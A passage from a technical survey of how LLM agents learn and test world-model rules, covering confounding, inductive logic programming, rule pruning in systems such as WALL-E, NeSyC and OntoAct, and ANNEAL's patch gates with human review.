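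Diagnosis is also easier in ANNEAL's setting than in a game. The booking service returns an error that identifies what it refused and why, whereas ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" for every kind of failed command. In the repairs that Hakim and colleagues list, the failure's label already includes the name of the operator that ANNEAL then repaired, such as `BookFlight`. Their results show that ANNEAL can repair an identified fault, but they are weaker evidence that it can trace a fault back through a long plan.

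### When a failure is just bad luck

So far, every failure has had a cause that the agent could find. But some actions fail at random. Suppose picking up an object fails 10% of the time whatever the circumstances. The agent fails once while it is raining and considers the rule "picking up objects always fails in the rain". If there are about a hundred equally plausible suspects, it might give this rule a 1% chance of being true beforehand. The rule predicts the failure with certainty and bad luck predicts it with a probability of 10%, so by Bayes' theorem

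P(rule | one failure) = (0.01 × 1) / (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 0.09

The failure has made the rule about nine times as likely, but the rule is still probably false. If the agent tries again in the rain and keeps failing, the rule's probability rises to about 50% after two failures in total, 91% after three and 99% after four. A single success in the rain would refute the rule.

Minimal Contrastive Search accepts a cause after one failure and one matching success. The success provides almost no evidence for the rule here, because picking up an object in dry weather works 90% of the time whether or not the rule is true. An agent that performs 100 such actions will have about ten random failures, and the search may attribute each one to a fact that didn't cause it.

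Prior knowledge can justify learning from a single event. If the agent had given the rule a 50% chance beforehand, one failure would have raised it to 91%. People learn to avoid fires after one burn partly because they already suspect that very hot things are dangerous. An LLM has this kind of knowledge, but Shahid and Rothe exclude it from the search. That protects the agent in worlds where common sense is wrong, but the agent needs more failures before it can trust a rule.

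ANNEAL has a filter for rare failures. Before it evaluates a patch in full, it checks that

P̂_err ≥ 1 − P_α

where P̂_err is the observed error rate for that class of failure and P_α is the share of errors that no rule could prevent, such as temporary outages. Hakim and colleagues give 0.25 as a typical value for P_α, so the observed rate must reach 75%. A fault that occurs 10% of the time would fail this test once the agent had seen enough attempts. After one attempt and one failure, however, the observed rate is 100%. In two tests of recurring faults, ANNEAL accepted a patch after the first failure. This was the right decision, because Hakim and colleagues had forced the same fault on every relevant task, but a single outage could look identical at that point.

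### Why more records may not reveal the cause

More data reduces errors caused by chance, but not errors caused by an unrecorded factor that influences both the action and its outcome. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (Song and Cai, conference paper, May 2027) analyses this problem for agents that coordinate several components, such as a shop's payment and delivery services.

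Take an invented shop where clerks choose between express and standard delivery. Half of all orders are in stock, which the clerks can see but the records omit. They choose express for 90% of the orders in stock and 10% of the others. Orders in stock arrive on time 95% of the time and the rest 15% of the time, and the choice of delivery makes no difference at all. The records then show that express orders usually arrive on time:

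P(on time | a clerk chose express) = 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.87

For standard orders the figure is only 23%. An agent that learns from these records will conclude that express delivery works, and may start to choose it for every order. But its choice doesn't put anything in stock, so the result is

P(on time | the agent always chooses express) = 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.55

A million more records would only make the agent more certain of the 87%. The stock level is a hidden common cause because it affects both what the clerks choose and when the order arrives. Predicting what follows an action in the records is therefore different from predicting the result of an intervention, in which the agent takes that action itself.

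Song and Cai prove that when the agent acts, even the best possible predictor trained on such records has an average squared error of at least the squared difference between its prediction and the true average outcome. In the shop, this lower bound is (0.87 − 0.55)², or about 0.10. In a simplified linear model, the bound grows with the square of the hidden factor's strength. When they raised that strength from 0 to 1 in a simulation, the squared error of a model trained on sequences of events rose from 0.043 to 16.3, while that of a model with the true causal structure stayed at about 0.04.

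Of these agents, OntoAct is the most exposed to confounding, because it extracts its rules from records such as maintenance logs, in which people chose the actions for reasons the log may omit. The other agents learn mainly from their own actions, which are interventions but are not chosen at random. For example, if the LLM sees an image of the scene and gathers wood only when the place looks safe, but the symbolic record omits safety, the record will make gathering wood look safer than it is.

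One remedy is to record the hidden factor. If the shop's records included stock levels, the agent could compare express and standard orders with the same stock status and find no difference. Even an indirect clue helps. In Song and Cai's simulation, the causal model's advantage fell by 48% as the observed action became a better indicator of the hidden factor.

Another remedy is for the agent to act and see what changes. Song and Cai's system, CausalCompose, treats each executed action as if it were an intervention and looks for responses in other components that repeatedly follow it in the same direction and after a similar delay. If q is the chance that the relevant intervention takes place on a given trial, r the chance that the system detects the response, and N the number of trials for each link, then

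P(missing at least one true link) ≤ (number of true links) × exp(−Nqr)

With 10 true links, q = 0.5 and r = 0.8, 14 trials per link are enough for a 95% chance of finding them all. The bound doesn't cover false links, which can be added by coincidence because the theorem's rule accepts a link after one successful trial. If the LLM's choice of action depends on something hidden, executing the action doesn't remove the resulting bias.

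Song and Cai compared CausalCompose with a model that predicts from recorded sequences. On τ-bench, which simulates customer service, CausalCompose completed 54.9% of retail tasks, while the sequence model completed 33.3%. Their respective rates were 39.1% and 33.3% on airline tasks, and 49.6% and 37.3% in ALFWorld. Song and Cai conclude that causal structure helps most where an agent uses structured software tools, though the gain on airline tasks was smaller than the one in ALFWorld.

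Even with the correct causal graph, an agent without the rest of CausalCompose completed 52.4% of the retail tasks and only 23.8% of the airline tasks. In another test, highlighting the current goal raised success from 45% to 75% with the same correct graph. CausalCompose also checks prerequisites and can stop an action before it runs, so its lead doesn't measure the value of causal discovery alone.

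### Looking for surprises on purpose

The agents above mostly learn from surprises that occur while they pursue a task. The system in *WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025) deliberately seeks surprises, and its only task is to improve its predictions. An LLM predicts what will happen next, with a set of hypotheses about the environment in its prompt. A second LLM proposes revised hypotheses. A small neural network explores, and training rewards it for finding transitions that the current hypotheses predict badly.

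The reward is a graded measure of surprise:

surprise = −ln P(s′ | s, a, H)

where P is the probability that the predicting LLM gave to the state s′ that actually followed, given the previous state s, the action a and the hypotheses H. An outcome with a predicted probability of 50% earns 0.69, one with 1% earns 4.6, and one that the LLM was certain of earns nothing.

In each round the system keeps 150 transitions and tries a handful of revisions to its hypotheses. It always accepts a revision that makes those transitions more probable, and it sometimes accepts one that makes them slightly less probable, which helps it avoid getting stuck with mediocre hypotheses. The explorer then trains against the new hypotheses, and the cycle repeats 400 times.

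Levy and colleagues tested WorldLLM in a text game in which water makes seeds grow, a plant feeds a small herbivore and two plants feed a large one. They scored predictions over the whole run on a scale where 0 means no better than an LLM without hypotheses and 1 is perfect. Predictions about growing plants scored 0.62 with the curious explorer and 0.34 with a random one, and those about large herbivores scored 0.60 and 0.40. A scripted explorer that collected the same mix of transitions as the test set led to higher scores, 0.81 for plants and 0.74 for large herbivores.

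Levy and colleagues point out that surprise is a poor guide when outcomes are random. Once the LLM has learned a fixed rule, the reward for testing it falls to zero, but tossing a fair coin still gives a reward of 0.69 when the LLM correctly predicts 50% for each side. An explorer that pursues surprise could therefore keep tossing the coin. The alternative is to reward changes in the LLM's predictions, because the predictions stop changing once there is nothing left to learn. This worked badly in the text game, where the explorer spent most of its time moving around and the score for growing plants fell to −0.07. A version that measured changes separately for each type of transition reached 0.42, but people had to define the types.

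The game also suited the simpler reward. Its outcomes are not random, and its more complex events have longer descriptions. Longer descriptions are harder for an LLM to predict, so the reward led the explorer towards the more complex events. Levy and colleagues don't expect this match between complexity and difficulty of prediction in richer environments.

Like IfR's rules, WorldLLM's hypotheses are plain sentences, and some just repeat examples the system has seen. When Levy and colleagues changed the wording of the game's observations, the hypotheses no longer helped with any of the growing events. They suggest that the limited ability of the small LLM they used, Phi-3-mini, may be part of the reason.

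The exploration also requires a lot of data. The neural network trained on 3,600 transitions per round, or 1.44 million over the full run, which is practical in a text game but not with a robot or a live booking system. Exploration could also be dangerous, because the agent has a reason to enter a fire if doing so would improve its theory of fire. The reward also doesn't favour the experiment that would best distinguish between two possible causes. An agent unsure whether the fire or the sheep had hurt it would learn most by approaching the sheep alone, but that could be the less surprising option.

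## Inducing a rule from episodes

An agent that has traced its lost health to a fire can explain that one event. To avoid other fires or other dangers, it needs a general rule, and many rules fit a single event. AGEL-Comp uses logic to search for a rule, while WALL-E, NeSyC and OntoAct have an LLM propose one.

### Inductive logic programming

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is a branch of machine learning, dating from the early 1990s, that learns logical rules from examples. The learner starts with background knowledge B, positive examples E⁺ and negative examples E⁻. It looks for a set of rules H, the hypothesis, such that

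B ∪ H ⊨ every example in E⁺

B ∪ H ⊭ any example in E⁻

The symbol ⊨ ("entails") means that if everything on the left is true, the right side must be true. The rules, together with what the learner already had, must therefore entail every positive example and no negative ones.

Choi and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to learn what it can pick up and from where. In slightly simplified form:

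```
background:  small(apple).  small(cup).  small(vase).
             light(apple).  light(cup).  fragile(vase).
             heavy(table).  heavy(shelf).
positive:    pickup(apple, table).   pickup(cup, shelf).
negative:    pickup(table, table).   pickup(vase, shelf).

h1:          pickup(Item, Place) :- small(Item), fragile(Item), heavy(Place).
h2:          pickup(Item, Place) :- small(Item), light(Item), heavy(Place).
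```

Rule h1 fails because it entails a negative example, picking up the vase, and neither of the positive examples. Rule h2 entails both positive examples and no negative ones, since the background facts don't include `small(table)` or `light(vase)`. If `light(vase)` were added, h2 would fail too, and the learner would need another condition, such as that the object is not fragile.

The two requirements alone don't force the learner to generalize. A hypothesis that just repeats the two positive examples satisfies both requirements, but it predicts nothing about a spoon. ILP systems therefore also prefer general rules or restrict the forms that rules can take.

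### Deriving the rule about fire

One such restriction is a metarule, a template that fixes the shape of a rule and leaves its predicates open. Two examples are:

```
P(X) :- Q(X).
P(X) :- Q(X, Y), R(Y).
```

P, Q and R can stand for any predicates. The first template covers rules like "X causes damage if X is harmful", and the second covers rules like "X is dangerous if X contains something hot". Shahid and Rothe don't print AGEL-Comp's metarules, but the first template is the simplest one that produces their rule.

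The derivation begins with `causes_damage(fire)`, the output of the search for a single cause, as its positive example. The existing rule base is the background knowledge, and in this passage of the paper it includes `is_harmful(fire)`. The steps are then:

1. Match P(X) with the example, so that P is `causes_damage` and X is `fire`.
2. Look for a property of fire in the background knowledge to serve as Q. The fact `is_harmful(fire)` supplies one.
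3. Put the variable back in place of `fire`, which gives `causes_damage(X) :- is_harmful(X)`.
4. Check that this clause and the background knowledge together entail `causes_damage(fire)`.

The positive example here is a hypothesis that fire caused the agent to lose health. The agent observed only the loss. If the hypothesis is wrong, the derivation extends the mistake from one event to a whole class of things.

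The rule also leaves out the action and the distance, so it applies equally to a fire on the far side of the map. The agent needs a further link between `approach(fire)` and damage. In Shahid and Rothe's account of the next plan, the verifier proves `causes_damage(agent)`. But X in the clause stands for the thing that does the damage, so the clause as written proves only `causes_damage(fire)`.

### Whether the agent already knew that fire is harmful

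`is_harmful(fire)` is a premise of the derivation, but in the coin story the agent learns it from the burn. How much the agent learns from one burn depends on which account is right.

Suppose a designer has already labelled both fire and thorns as harmful. At first the label has no effect, because no rule uses it. When a fire burns the agent, the agent links the label to damage and can now predict that thorns will hurt too. The agent learns a lot from one event, but the designer had already sorted things into harmful and harmless. If the designer had also labelled lava as harmful in a Mars world where lava is safe, the same burn would make the agent avoid lava.

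Now suppose the agent starts with neither clause. It has to create the predicate `is_harmful` itself, a step known as predicate invention, which Shahid and Rothe allow for. Together, the two new clauses predict only that fire causes damage, as the single fact `causes_damage(fire)` would. The predicate applies only to fire, and `p1` would work just as well as a name. It will apply to thorns only once they have hurt the agent or someone adds them. The predicate may become useful later if the agent learns other rules about harmful things. AGEL-Comp's similarity matching might also extend the rule to `flame`, but the clauses alone would not.

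A third possibility is that the agent has the general clause but no information about fire. It can then use abduction, inferring `is_harmful(fire)` because that fact would explain the burn.

| Known before the burn | Learned from the burn | What the agent newly predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Fire and thorns are harmful | Harmful things cause damage | Fire and thorns cause damage |
| Harmful things cause damage; thorns are harmful | Fire is harmful | Fire causes damage |
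| Neither clause | Both clauses | Fire causes damage |

Shahid and Rothe write that they train the verifier beforehand on "basic facts about the environment", but the paper doesn't list those facts, so its results can't show which of these kinds of learning took place.

### Other rules that fit the same burn

Suppose the background knowledge described the fire more fully: it is hot, it is orange, it gives light and it lies next to a coin. Many more rules would then account for the burn:

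| Rule | What else it covers |
|---|---|
| Fire causes damage | Nothing |
| Harmful things cause damage | Thorns |
| Hot things cause damage | A boiling pot |
| Things that give light cause damage | A lantern |
| Orange things cause damage | A pumpkin |
| Things next to a coin cause damage | A sheep beside a coin |
| Everything causes damage | Everything |

All seven rules entail `causes_damage(fire)`, and their predictions differ only for things that haven't yet hurt the agent. If the rule base lists n properties of fire, n rules fit when the template allows only one condition, and 2ⁿ − 1 fit when a rule may combine one or more of those properties. With ten properties, that is 10 rules versus 1,023.

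Negative examples reduce the number of candidate rules. A harmless pumpkin rules out the rule about orange things and every other rule whose conditions it meets. If the pumpkin shares four of the fire's ten properties, 6 of the 10 single-condition rules remain, as do 1,008 of the 1,023 combinations. Shahid and Rothe mention a small set of negative examples when they discuss how much computation the search takes, but they don't use any to derive the fire rule.

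The burn alone is therefore not enough to select the rule "harmful things cause damage". In AGEL-Comp's example, a template that requires a condition excludes the first and last rules in the table. The vocabulary excludes the other alternatives, because `is_harmful` is the only property of fire in the background knowledge. An LLM given the same event would probably pick "hot things cause damage" based on its prior knowledge.

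Shahid and Rothe argue that isolating one cause first makes induction efficient, because few rules remain to search. The narrower search does take less computation, but it adds no evidence for the rule it finds.

### WALL-E asks for failure conditions and then for code

Zhou and colleagues use two prompts. In the first, they give the LLM a batch of recent transitions, each marked as a success or a failure, and the rules the agent already has. They ask it for new rules that agree with all of these transitions and that each describe a condition under which an action fails. They also tell it to use its own knowledge of the environment and not to write rules about particular items or tools.

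The output is a list of English sentences, each with a way to check it. One rule learned in ALFWorld amounts to this: taking an item fails if the agent is already holding one, which the agent can check by looking at `item_in_hand`. The second prompt supplies this sentence and the format of states and actions, and the LLM returns a Python function. In shortened form:

```
def take_needs_free_hand(state, action):
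    if action["name"] == "take" and state["item_in_hand"]["item_name"]:
        return "Already holding an item.", False, "Put it down first."
    return "", True, ""
```

The LLM can build a rule from any fields of the state, combined in any way Python allows, so it can express conditions that a designer of metarules might not have foreseen.

The LLM doesn't always generalize as far as it is prompted to. In ALFWorld, it wrote separate rules that the agent must be at the fridge to open it and at a drawer to open it. A single rule that the agent must be at whatever it opens would also have covered cabinets and microwaves. Five of the nine Mars rules apply only to a named target: a sapling, a table, iron, stone or a plant. One of them blocks the agent from placing a table when another is in view, which is advice about saving materials rather than a condition under which the action fails.

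It is also hard to tell how much the LLM learned from the transitions. The printed Mars rules include needing a wooden pickaxe to mine stone and a stone pickaxe to mine iron. Both requirements also hold in ordinary Crafter, so an LLM familiar with the game could have written them without seeing the transitions.

### NeSyC revises its rules over several rounds

NeSyC's examples are whole situations, each a set of logical facts. The agent sorts them into positive examples, where the action was possible, and negative ones, where it wasn't. The rules must allow the action in every positive example and rule it out in every negative one. The agent needs few episodes to start, only ten for ALFWorld. Choi and colleagues had ChatGPT generate transitions, including failed actions, from information about the environment's scenes and rules. Some of the early failures may therefore reflect an LLM's predictions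 rather than what happened in the environment. The agent adds its own successes and failures later.

Each round has three steps:

1. The LLM receives a random batch of examples and a list of permitted predicates. It writes background facts, such as `openable(refrigerator)`.
2. The LLM proposes the most general rules it can find that fit the examples.
3. An answer-set solver tests the proposals against all the stored examples, and feedback from the test goes into the next prompt.

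A typical precondition rule is a constraint:

```
:- action(pick_up(O, L), T), not at(O, L, T).
```

It rules out any plan in which the agent picks up object O from location L at time T when O isn't there. An effect rule has the action as its condition and the resulting state as its conclusion, for example `holding(O, T) :- action(pick_up(O, L), T)`.

The second step borrows subsumption from ILP, a test of whether one rule is more general than another. A rule subsumes another if replacing its variables can turn it into part of the other rule. For example, h2 above subsumes any rule with the same conclusion and the same three conditions plus another. The prompt leads the LLM through such comparisons. When Choi and colleagues replaced this prompt with a simple one, success on ALFWorld in their unchanging setting fell from 82.9% to 41.5%.

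The feedback depends on a score for how well the best proposal separates successes from failures. Choi and colleagues don't specify whether the LLM also receives the examples its rules got wrong in the solver's check. In Lee and colleagues' rebuilt version, the LLM receives feedback on labelled examples and a report of any statement the solver couldn't process.

Further rounds helped most of the LLMs that Choi and colleagues tried. With GPT-4o, the success rate rose from 64.2% using the first round's rules to 90.2% using the final rules. With the much smaller Llama-3-8B, it fell from 43.9% to 40.2% because conflicts and errors in the rules persisted. More varied experience also helped. In a sequence of eight ALFWorld phases, the success rate on 50 unseen tasks was 38.3% with the rules from the first phase and 91.5% with those from the last.

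### OntoAct turns named things into types and roles

Lee and colleagues test OntoAct in Tacit-FLE, a benchmark built on the factory game Factorio, where an agent has to find and repair a hidden fault with the help of old maintenance logs. One case involves two machines, st-04 and st-05:

```
old log:      st-04's output setting did not match the plan;
              replacing st-04 restored the setting
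plan:         st-05 should make mat-231
inspection:   st-05 is set to make mat-232
```

The log contains nothing about st-05. To use it, the agent has to replace the name `st-04` with a variable for any machine. The resulting pattern might read:

```
condition:    configured_output(m) ≠ planned_output(m), where m is a machine
repair:       replace(m)
```

Substituting st-05 for m gives mat-232 ≠ mat-231, which is true, so the repair on one machine suggests the same repair on the other. The agent also has to leave the product names out of the rule and keep the mismatch between the two readings, since another machine may be supposed to make mat-232.

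A rule about a whole type can also be too broad. In some Tacit-FLE plants, storage units inside a production line normally sit empty, while those that hold raw materials should always have stock. A rule that treats every empty storage unit as a fault would send the agent to the wrong place. An operating note explains the difference, and OntoAct stores this as a separate axiom: an empty internal unit is not evidence of a fault.

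OntoAct's schema partly serves as a set of metarules. In Mars, for example, it provides templates for rules about collecting, crafting, placing and walking, and the LLM fills them in. This gives the LLM less freedom than WALL-E's prompts do, but a program can easily read the resulting rules.

An agent doesn't necessarily need formal types to carry a repair from one machine to another. Across the three plant sizes, OntoAct repaired all 32 faults of this kind. IfR, which writes its rules as ordinary sentences, repaired 29.

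### Exact search or broad proposals

A search through templates can examine every rule they allow, so it can find all the rules that fit the examples. If none fits, the designer can conclude that the templates or the vocabulary are too narrow.

This is practical only while the space of possible rules is small. With 50 properties, there are 50 possible rules with one condition, 1,225 with two and 19,600 with three, not counting relations between objects. The space also has to contain the true rule. If fire hurts only an agent without armour, a template with one condition on the fire can't express that, no matter how many burns the agent records.

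An LLM can go straight to a plausible rule with several conditions, without working through thousands of others. But nothing guarantees that its proposal fits even the examples in its prompt. The sample of NeSyC's learned rules for ALFWorld includes this constraint:

```
:- action(pick_up(O, L), T), not holding(O, T).
```

One constraint that Choi and colleagues give forbids the agent to pick up anything it isn't already holding. One of their positive examples is picking up a book, with no fact that the agent already holds it, so the constraint rejects an action that should be possible. Elsewhere they give a sensible constraint that forbids picking anything up while holding something. An agent with both constraints could never pick up anything. A solver can detect the error if the stored examples include a pick-up that worked.

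## Testing, pruning and withdrawing rules

An LLM can propose a rule that forbids something the agent does all the time, such as picking up an object it isn't already holding. A system can catch many such mistakes by testing each candidate rule on recorded transitions. The test can reveal false rejections, where the rule blocks an action that would have worked, and missed rejections, where it allows an action that fails or does harm. Systems weigh these errors differently, and only some can remove a rule that later proves wrong.

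### Keeping the rules that correct the most mistakes

WALL-E selects rules by looking at the LLM's wrong predictions. A rule covers a wrong prediction if it applies to that transition and gives the right answer. The agent looks for a set R of at most l rules that together cover as many wrong predictions as possible:

maximize | ⋃ cover(r) over all r in R |, subject to |R| ≤ l

Comparing every possible set soon becomes impractical, so Zhou and colleagues use a greedy algorithm:

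1. For each rule, count the wrong predictions it covers that no chosen rule covers yet.
2. Keep the rule with the highest count.
3. Repeat until the chosen rules cover everything, no other rule adds anything, or the set reaches its limit.

Suppose the agent has tried and failed ten times to make an item, and the LLM predicted success each time. The agent had no wood in attempts 1 to 5 and no stone in attempts 6 to 10. There was also no table nearby in six of the ten attempts.

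| Rule | Wrong predictions it covers |
|---|---|
| A: making fails with no table nearby | 2, 3, 4, 7, 8, 9 |
| B: making fails without wood | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| C: making fails without stone | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 |

The algorithm keeps A first because it covers six attempts. B and C would now each add two attempts (1 and 5 for B, 6 and 10 for C), so the algorithm picks either one, say B. In the third round it adds C, and the set covers all ten. With a limit of two rules, it would stop at eight, although B and C together cover all ten. Greedy selection can therefore miss the best set, but it is proven to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

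Pruning made a large difference in Mars. With no limit on the number of rules, the pruning algorithm kept six, and the agent earned an average reward of 6.7. The reward fell to 5.7 with three rules and 4.3 with one. When Zhou and colleagues kept every candidate rule, the reward fell to 1.5, lower than the 3.8 earned by an agent whose world model had no rules. They attribute this to noisy and conflicting rules.

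The algorithm counts the mistakes a rule corrects but not the correct predictions it overturns. Suppose the LLM also proposes rule D, "making always fails". D covers all ten attempts, so the algorithm would choose it first and stop, and the agent would never make anything again. WALL-E instructs the LLM to propose rules that agree with all the transitions in the prompt, which should discourage D, but the selection step would not reject it.

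Pruning removes rules that correct no wrong predictions, including those that only spoil correct ones. But it might well keep the faulty function that rejects every attempt to place a table, because that function correctly predicts every failed attempt. Zhou and colleagues report that the learned knowledge eventually corrected 92.3% of a set of wrong predictions, though this figure also leaves out false rejections.

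### Counting both kinds of error

NeSyC's score includes the successes as well:

score = true positive rate − false positive rate

The true positive rate is the share of possible actions that the rules allow, and the false positive rate is the share of impossible actions that they allow. The score therefore equals 1 minus the false rejection rate minus the missed rejection rate. Suppose the agent has recorded 20 possible actions and 10 impossible ones:

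| Rules | Possible actions allowed | Impossible actions allowed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 20 of 20 | 10 of 10 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Forbid everything | 0 of 20 | 0 of 10 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Lenient | 18 of 20 | 2 of 10 | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 |
| Cautious | 14 of 20 | 0 of 10 | 0.7 − 0 = 0.7 |

A rule like D now scores zero. The lenient and cautious rules tie, although they would lead to very different behaviour. The score doesn't include the consequences of a failed action. The lenient rules are probably better in a text game, where a failed command wastes one step, but the cautious ones may be better for a robot that could break something.

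Choi and colleagues give extra weight to examples from the current environment. Suppose 4 of the 20 possible actions come from a new kitchen, and the rules wrongly forbid those four but allow the rest. The true positive rate is 16/20, or 0.8, when every example counts equally. Counting each new-kitchen example three times would lower the rate to 16/28, or about 0.57, and give rules that work in the new kitchen a clearer advantage.

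NeSyC ranks the candidates by score. When it reaches its last permitted round, it accepts the best-scoring rules it has, however low their score.

### Discarding a rule after one false rejection

Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Progress and Feasibility*, use a stricter test. Their agent has two memories. One holds stage-by-stage outlines of successful attempts, which help the LLM decide what to do next. The other holds Python rules that block commands the environment would reject. A ReAct agent first attempts 50 training tasks to fill both memories. An LLM then compares the commands that worked with those the environment rejected, and writes rules to explain the rejections.

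A program runs every rule on all the recorded transitions and discards any rule that rejects even one command that worked. It would discard Rule D as soon as the records contained one successful attempt to make something. The program then greedily selects the remaining rules that cover the most refused commands.

Wen and colleagues used ALFWorld, WebShop and TextCraft, a text game about crafting in which the agent often has to make intermediate materials first.

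| | ALFWorld | WebShop | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands that worked | 644 | 190 | 497 |
| Refused commands | 159 | 50 | 219 |
| Candidate rules | 17 | 8 | 7 |
| Rules with no false rejection | 15 | 8 | 7 |
| Rules kept | 6 | 2 | 3 |

Only two of the 32 candidate rules wrongly rejected a command, but this is weak evidence of quality, because the LLM wrote the rules from the same transitions that the program used to test them. The greedy selection removed 19 more, mostly or entirely because they added no coverage. The surviving rules are simple. The two for WebShop allow searching only on pages that support it and clicking only on things that are on the page.

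With GPT-4o as its LLM, the agent completed 94.8% of tasks in ALFWorld, 51% in WebShop and 94% in TextCraft. The best competing agents reached 88.8%, 35% and 88%. WALL-E 2.0 completed 82.8% of the ALFWorld tasks in this comparison but 98% in its own paper, so such results depend heavily on the set-up.

Wen and colleagues also removed each memory in turn and ran the agent on all the ALFWorld test tasks:

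| Memory | Tasks completed | Commands refused | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 76.9% | 16.7% | 22.6 |
| Outlines only | 85.8% | 26.3% | 20.5 |
| Rules only | 90.3% | 13.0% | 20.3 |
| Both | 94.8% | 11.8% | 14.6 |

The rules alone helped more than the outlines alone. The outlines on their own even led to more refused commands, perhaps because the LLM followed them without checking whether each step was possible yet.

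Wen and colleagues compared ways of applying the rules on a subset of 50 tasks, keeping the outlines in every condition. The agent completed 44 tasks without rules, 42 with the rules as text in its prompt, 47 with the Python functions and 46 with both. Using both led to the fewest refused commands, 4.7%. Wen and colleagues suggest that rules in a prompt can make the agent too cautious, but the differences in completed tasks are so small that they could be due to chance.

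The test can also lead the program to discard rules that prevent harm, because it counts a command as successful unless the environment refuses it. When the agent walked up to the fire and lost 50 health points, its command counted as a success. A rule against approaching fires would reject that command, so the program would discard the rule.

### What a perfect record can't rule out

A rule with no false rejections in the records may still cause some later. As an illustration, suppose a rule has passed on 100 recorded successes, all independent and typical of what the agent will meet. If the rule's true false rejection rate is p, it passes all 100 with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This probability drops to 5% at

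p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

At 95% confidence, then, the rule might still reject about 3% of the actions that would work. At that rate, the chance of at least one false rejection in a 50-step task would be

1 − (1 − 0.03)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78

The 3% is the highest plausible rate given the records, not the most likely one. The same calculation gives about 0.5% for the 644 successes from ALFWorld. But a rule about putting things down can falsely reject an action only when the agent is putting something down. If 60 of the 644 successes were actions of this type, the limit for them would be about 5%. Steps from the same episode resemble one another, so they provide less evidence than independent steps would.

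Choosing among many candidates weakens the bound further. Suppose an LLM proposes 20 rules that each have a false rejection rate of 3%. Each rule has about a 5% chance of passing on 100 successes, but if their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 62%. At 95% confidence, a limit that holds for all 20 rules at once would be about 6%, instead of the 3% limit for a single rule. Testing the chosen rules on successes that were not used to write or choose them would avoid this problem.

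### ANNEAL's gates

ANNEAL puts each proposed repair, or patch, through a series of checks called gates. The LLM must write the patch in a fixed format that allows only three kinds of edit: a new precondition, a corrected effect or an updated schema for outside software. In the hotel example, where the booking service refused a corporate card, the patch adds the precondition `not_blocked_card(card, dates)`. A program rejects any patch that doesn't fit this format. It also checks whether the patch contradicts earlier edits, and may refer a conflict to a person.

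The patch then receives a score:

score = 0.40 × plausibility + 0.25 × consistency + 0.25 × utility − 0.10 × risk − budget penalty

Plausibility measures how much more probability the LLM assigns to the patch than to no change. Consistency is 1 if the patched operator does not contradict the current state or the domain's fixed rules, and 0 otherwise. Utility is the share of 20 similar past failures that the patch would have prevented, with half credit for partial improvements. Risk combines the chance of violating a value rule with the share of the rule base that the patch affects. The penalty applies only when the evaluation takes too long.

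The hotel patch's values of 0.97, 1, 0.8 and 0.122 give a score of 0.826. Hakim and colleagues report 0.838, which is the total without the risk term. Both figures are far above the pass mark of 0.18. That mark is very low, since a patch gets 0.25 just for being consistent, but any patch that scores below 0.5 or has a risk above 0.6 needs a person's approval.

Two further checks can block a patch regardless of its score. The value check blocks patches that would enable a prohibited action or weaken an obligation. The causal check blocks patches if the evidence for the cause is below 0.5 or the impact on other things is above 0.6, both on scales from 0 to 1. The hotel patch passes the causal check, with 0.9 for evidence and 0.2 for impact.

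The patch then gets up to eight trial runs in a sandbox, where mistakes have no outside effects. It must succeed in at least 80% of them, but if fewer than eight examples are available, a single failure is enough to reject it. The hotel patch passed all five of its runs. A patch that fails 45% of the time would also pass five runs about once in 20 attempts, so the trials mainly catch serious faults.

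ANNEAL then commits the patch, which means it adds the patch to the operators the planner uses. It also stores the reasons for the change, the failure that prompted it and the edits needed to undo it. From then on, it tracks a trust score based on the patch's successes s and failures f:

trust = (s + 2) / (s + f + 3)

A patch's trust starts at 2/3, and the hotel patch reached 3/4 after its first success. If trust is below 0.3 over ten tasks, ANNEAL rolls the patch back to the earlier version of the operator. This takes at least nine failures in ten tasks, because with two successes and eight failures trust is still 4/13, or about 0.31. A person's approval counts as five successes, so an approved patch could fail 15 times in a row and stay in place. Hakim and colleagues observed no rollbacks, so their tests don't show how well this safeguard works.

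The trust score may also miss a precondition that is too strict, because the planner then avoids actions that would have worked and the agent never collects the evidence that would refute the precondition. Hakim and colleagues looked for this problem in three sets of 30 runs, some of which sent valid requests to patched operators. All the runs succeeded both before and after the patches. For example, a valid promotional code still worked after a patch had tightened the operator for those codes.

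### The price of review

Removing the value and causal checks made no difference in the routine tests, where the patches were low-risk. Hakim and colleagues therefore built a stress suite of six online orders that all fail because the ordering service has changed how it authenticates requests. The LLM proposes replacing the old authentication token with a signed one, which is the correct repair.

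| Setting | Patches proposed | Sent for human review | Committed | Orders recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates on | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 of 6 |
| Gates off | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 of 6 |

With the gates on, the causal check flagged each patch as high-impact for authentication and referred it to a person for a decision. No one approved any of the patches during the test, so all six orders failed. With the gates off, ANNEAL committed the first patch and the other five orders went through without another repair.

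The six orders were lost because changes had to be reviewed. A mistaken change to authentication could expose customers' accounts, so a company may reasonably prefer some failed orders to an unreviewed change. The automatic part takes only about a second per patch, so the delay depends mostly on how quickly a person responds. One early approval would probably have saved the remaining orders, since one commit was enough with the gates off.

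The stress suite doesn't measure the benefit of reviewing patches, because every proposed patch was correct. Hakim and colleagues also tested the gates on eight made-up patches, some of them unsafe, and all eight decisions matched the expected ones. However, the paper describes these cases inconsistently. The main text reports three commits, three escalations and two vetoes, while an appendix table lists four safe patches, two escalations and two vetoes. Eight cases are too few to estimate how often the gates would make a mistake.

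### Beliefs that fade

ANNEAL either keeps a patch or removes it entirely, but *PSALM-V* (Zhu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that withdraws rules gradually. The system learns the preconditions and effects of actions in visual environments, including a real robot arm that stacks blocks. For each possible statement, such as "the arm must be empty before it picks up a block", it stores a degree of belief between 0 and 1.

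In each round, the system assembles a complete set of preconditions and effects at random, including each statement with a probability equal to its belief. A planner then searches for a plan that works under these rules. If it finds none, or if the plan fails, the LLM examines what happened on further attempts and proposes preconditions and effects again. A newly proposed statement normally starts with a belief of 1. After that, the update is

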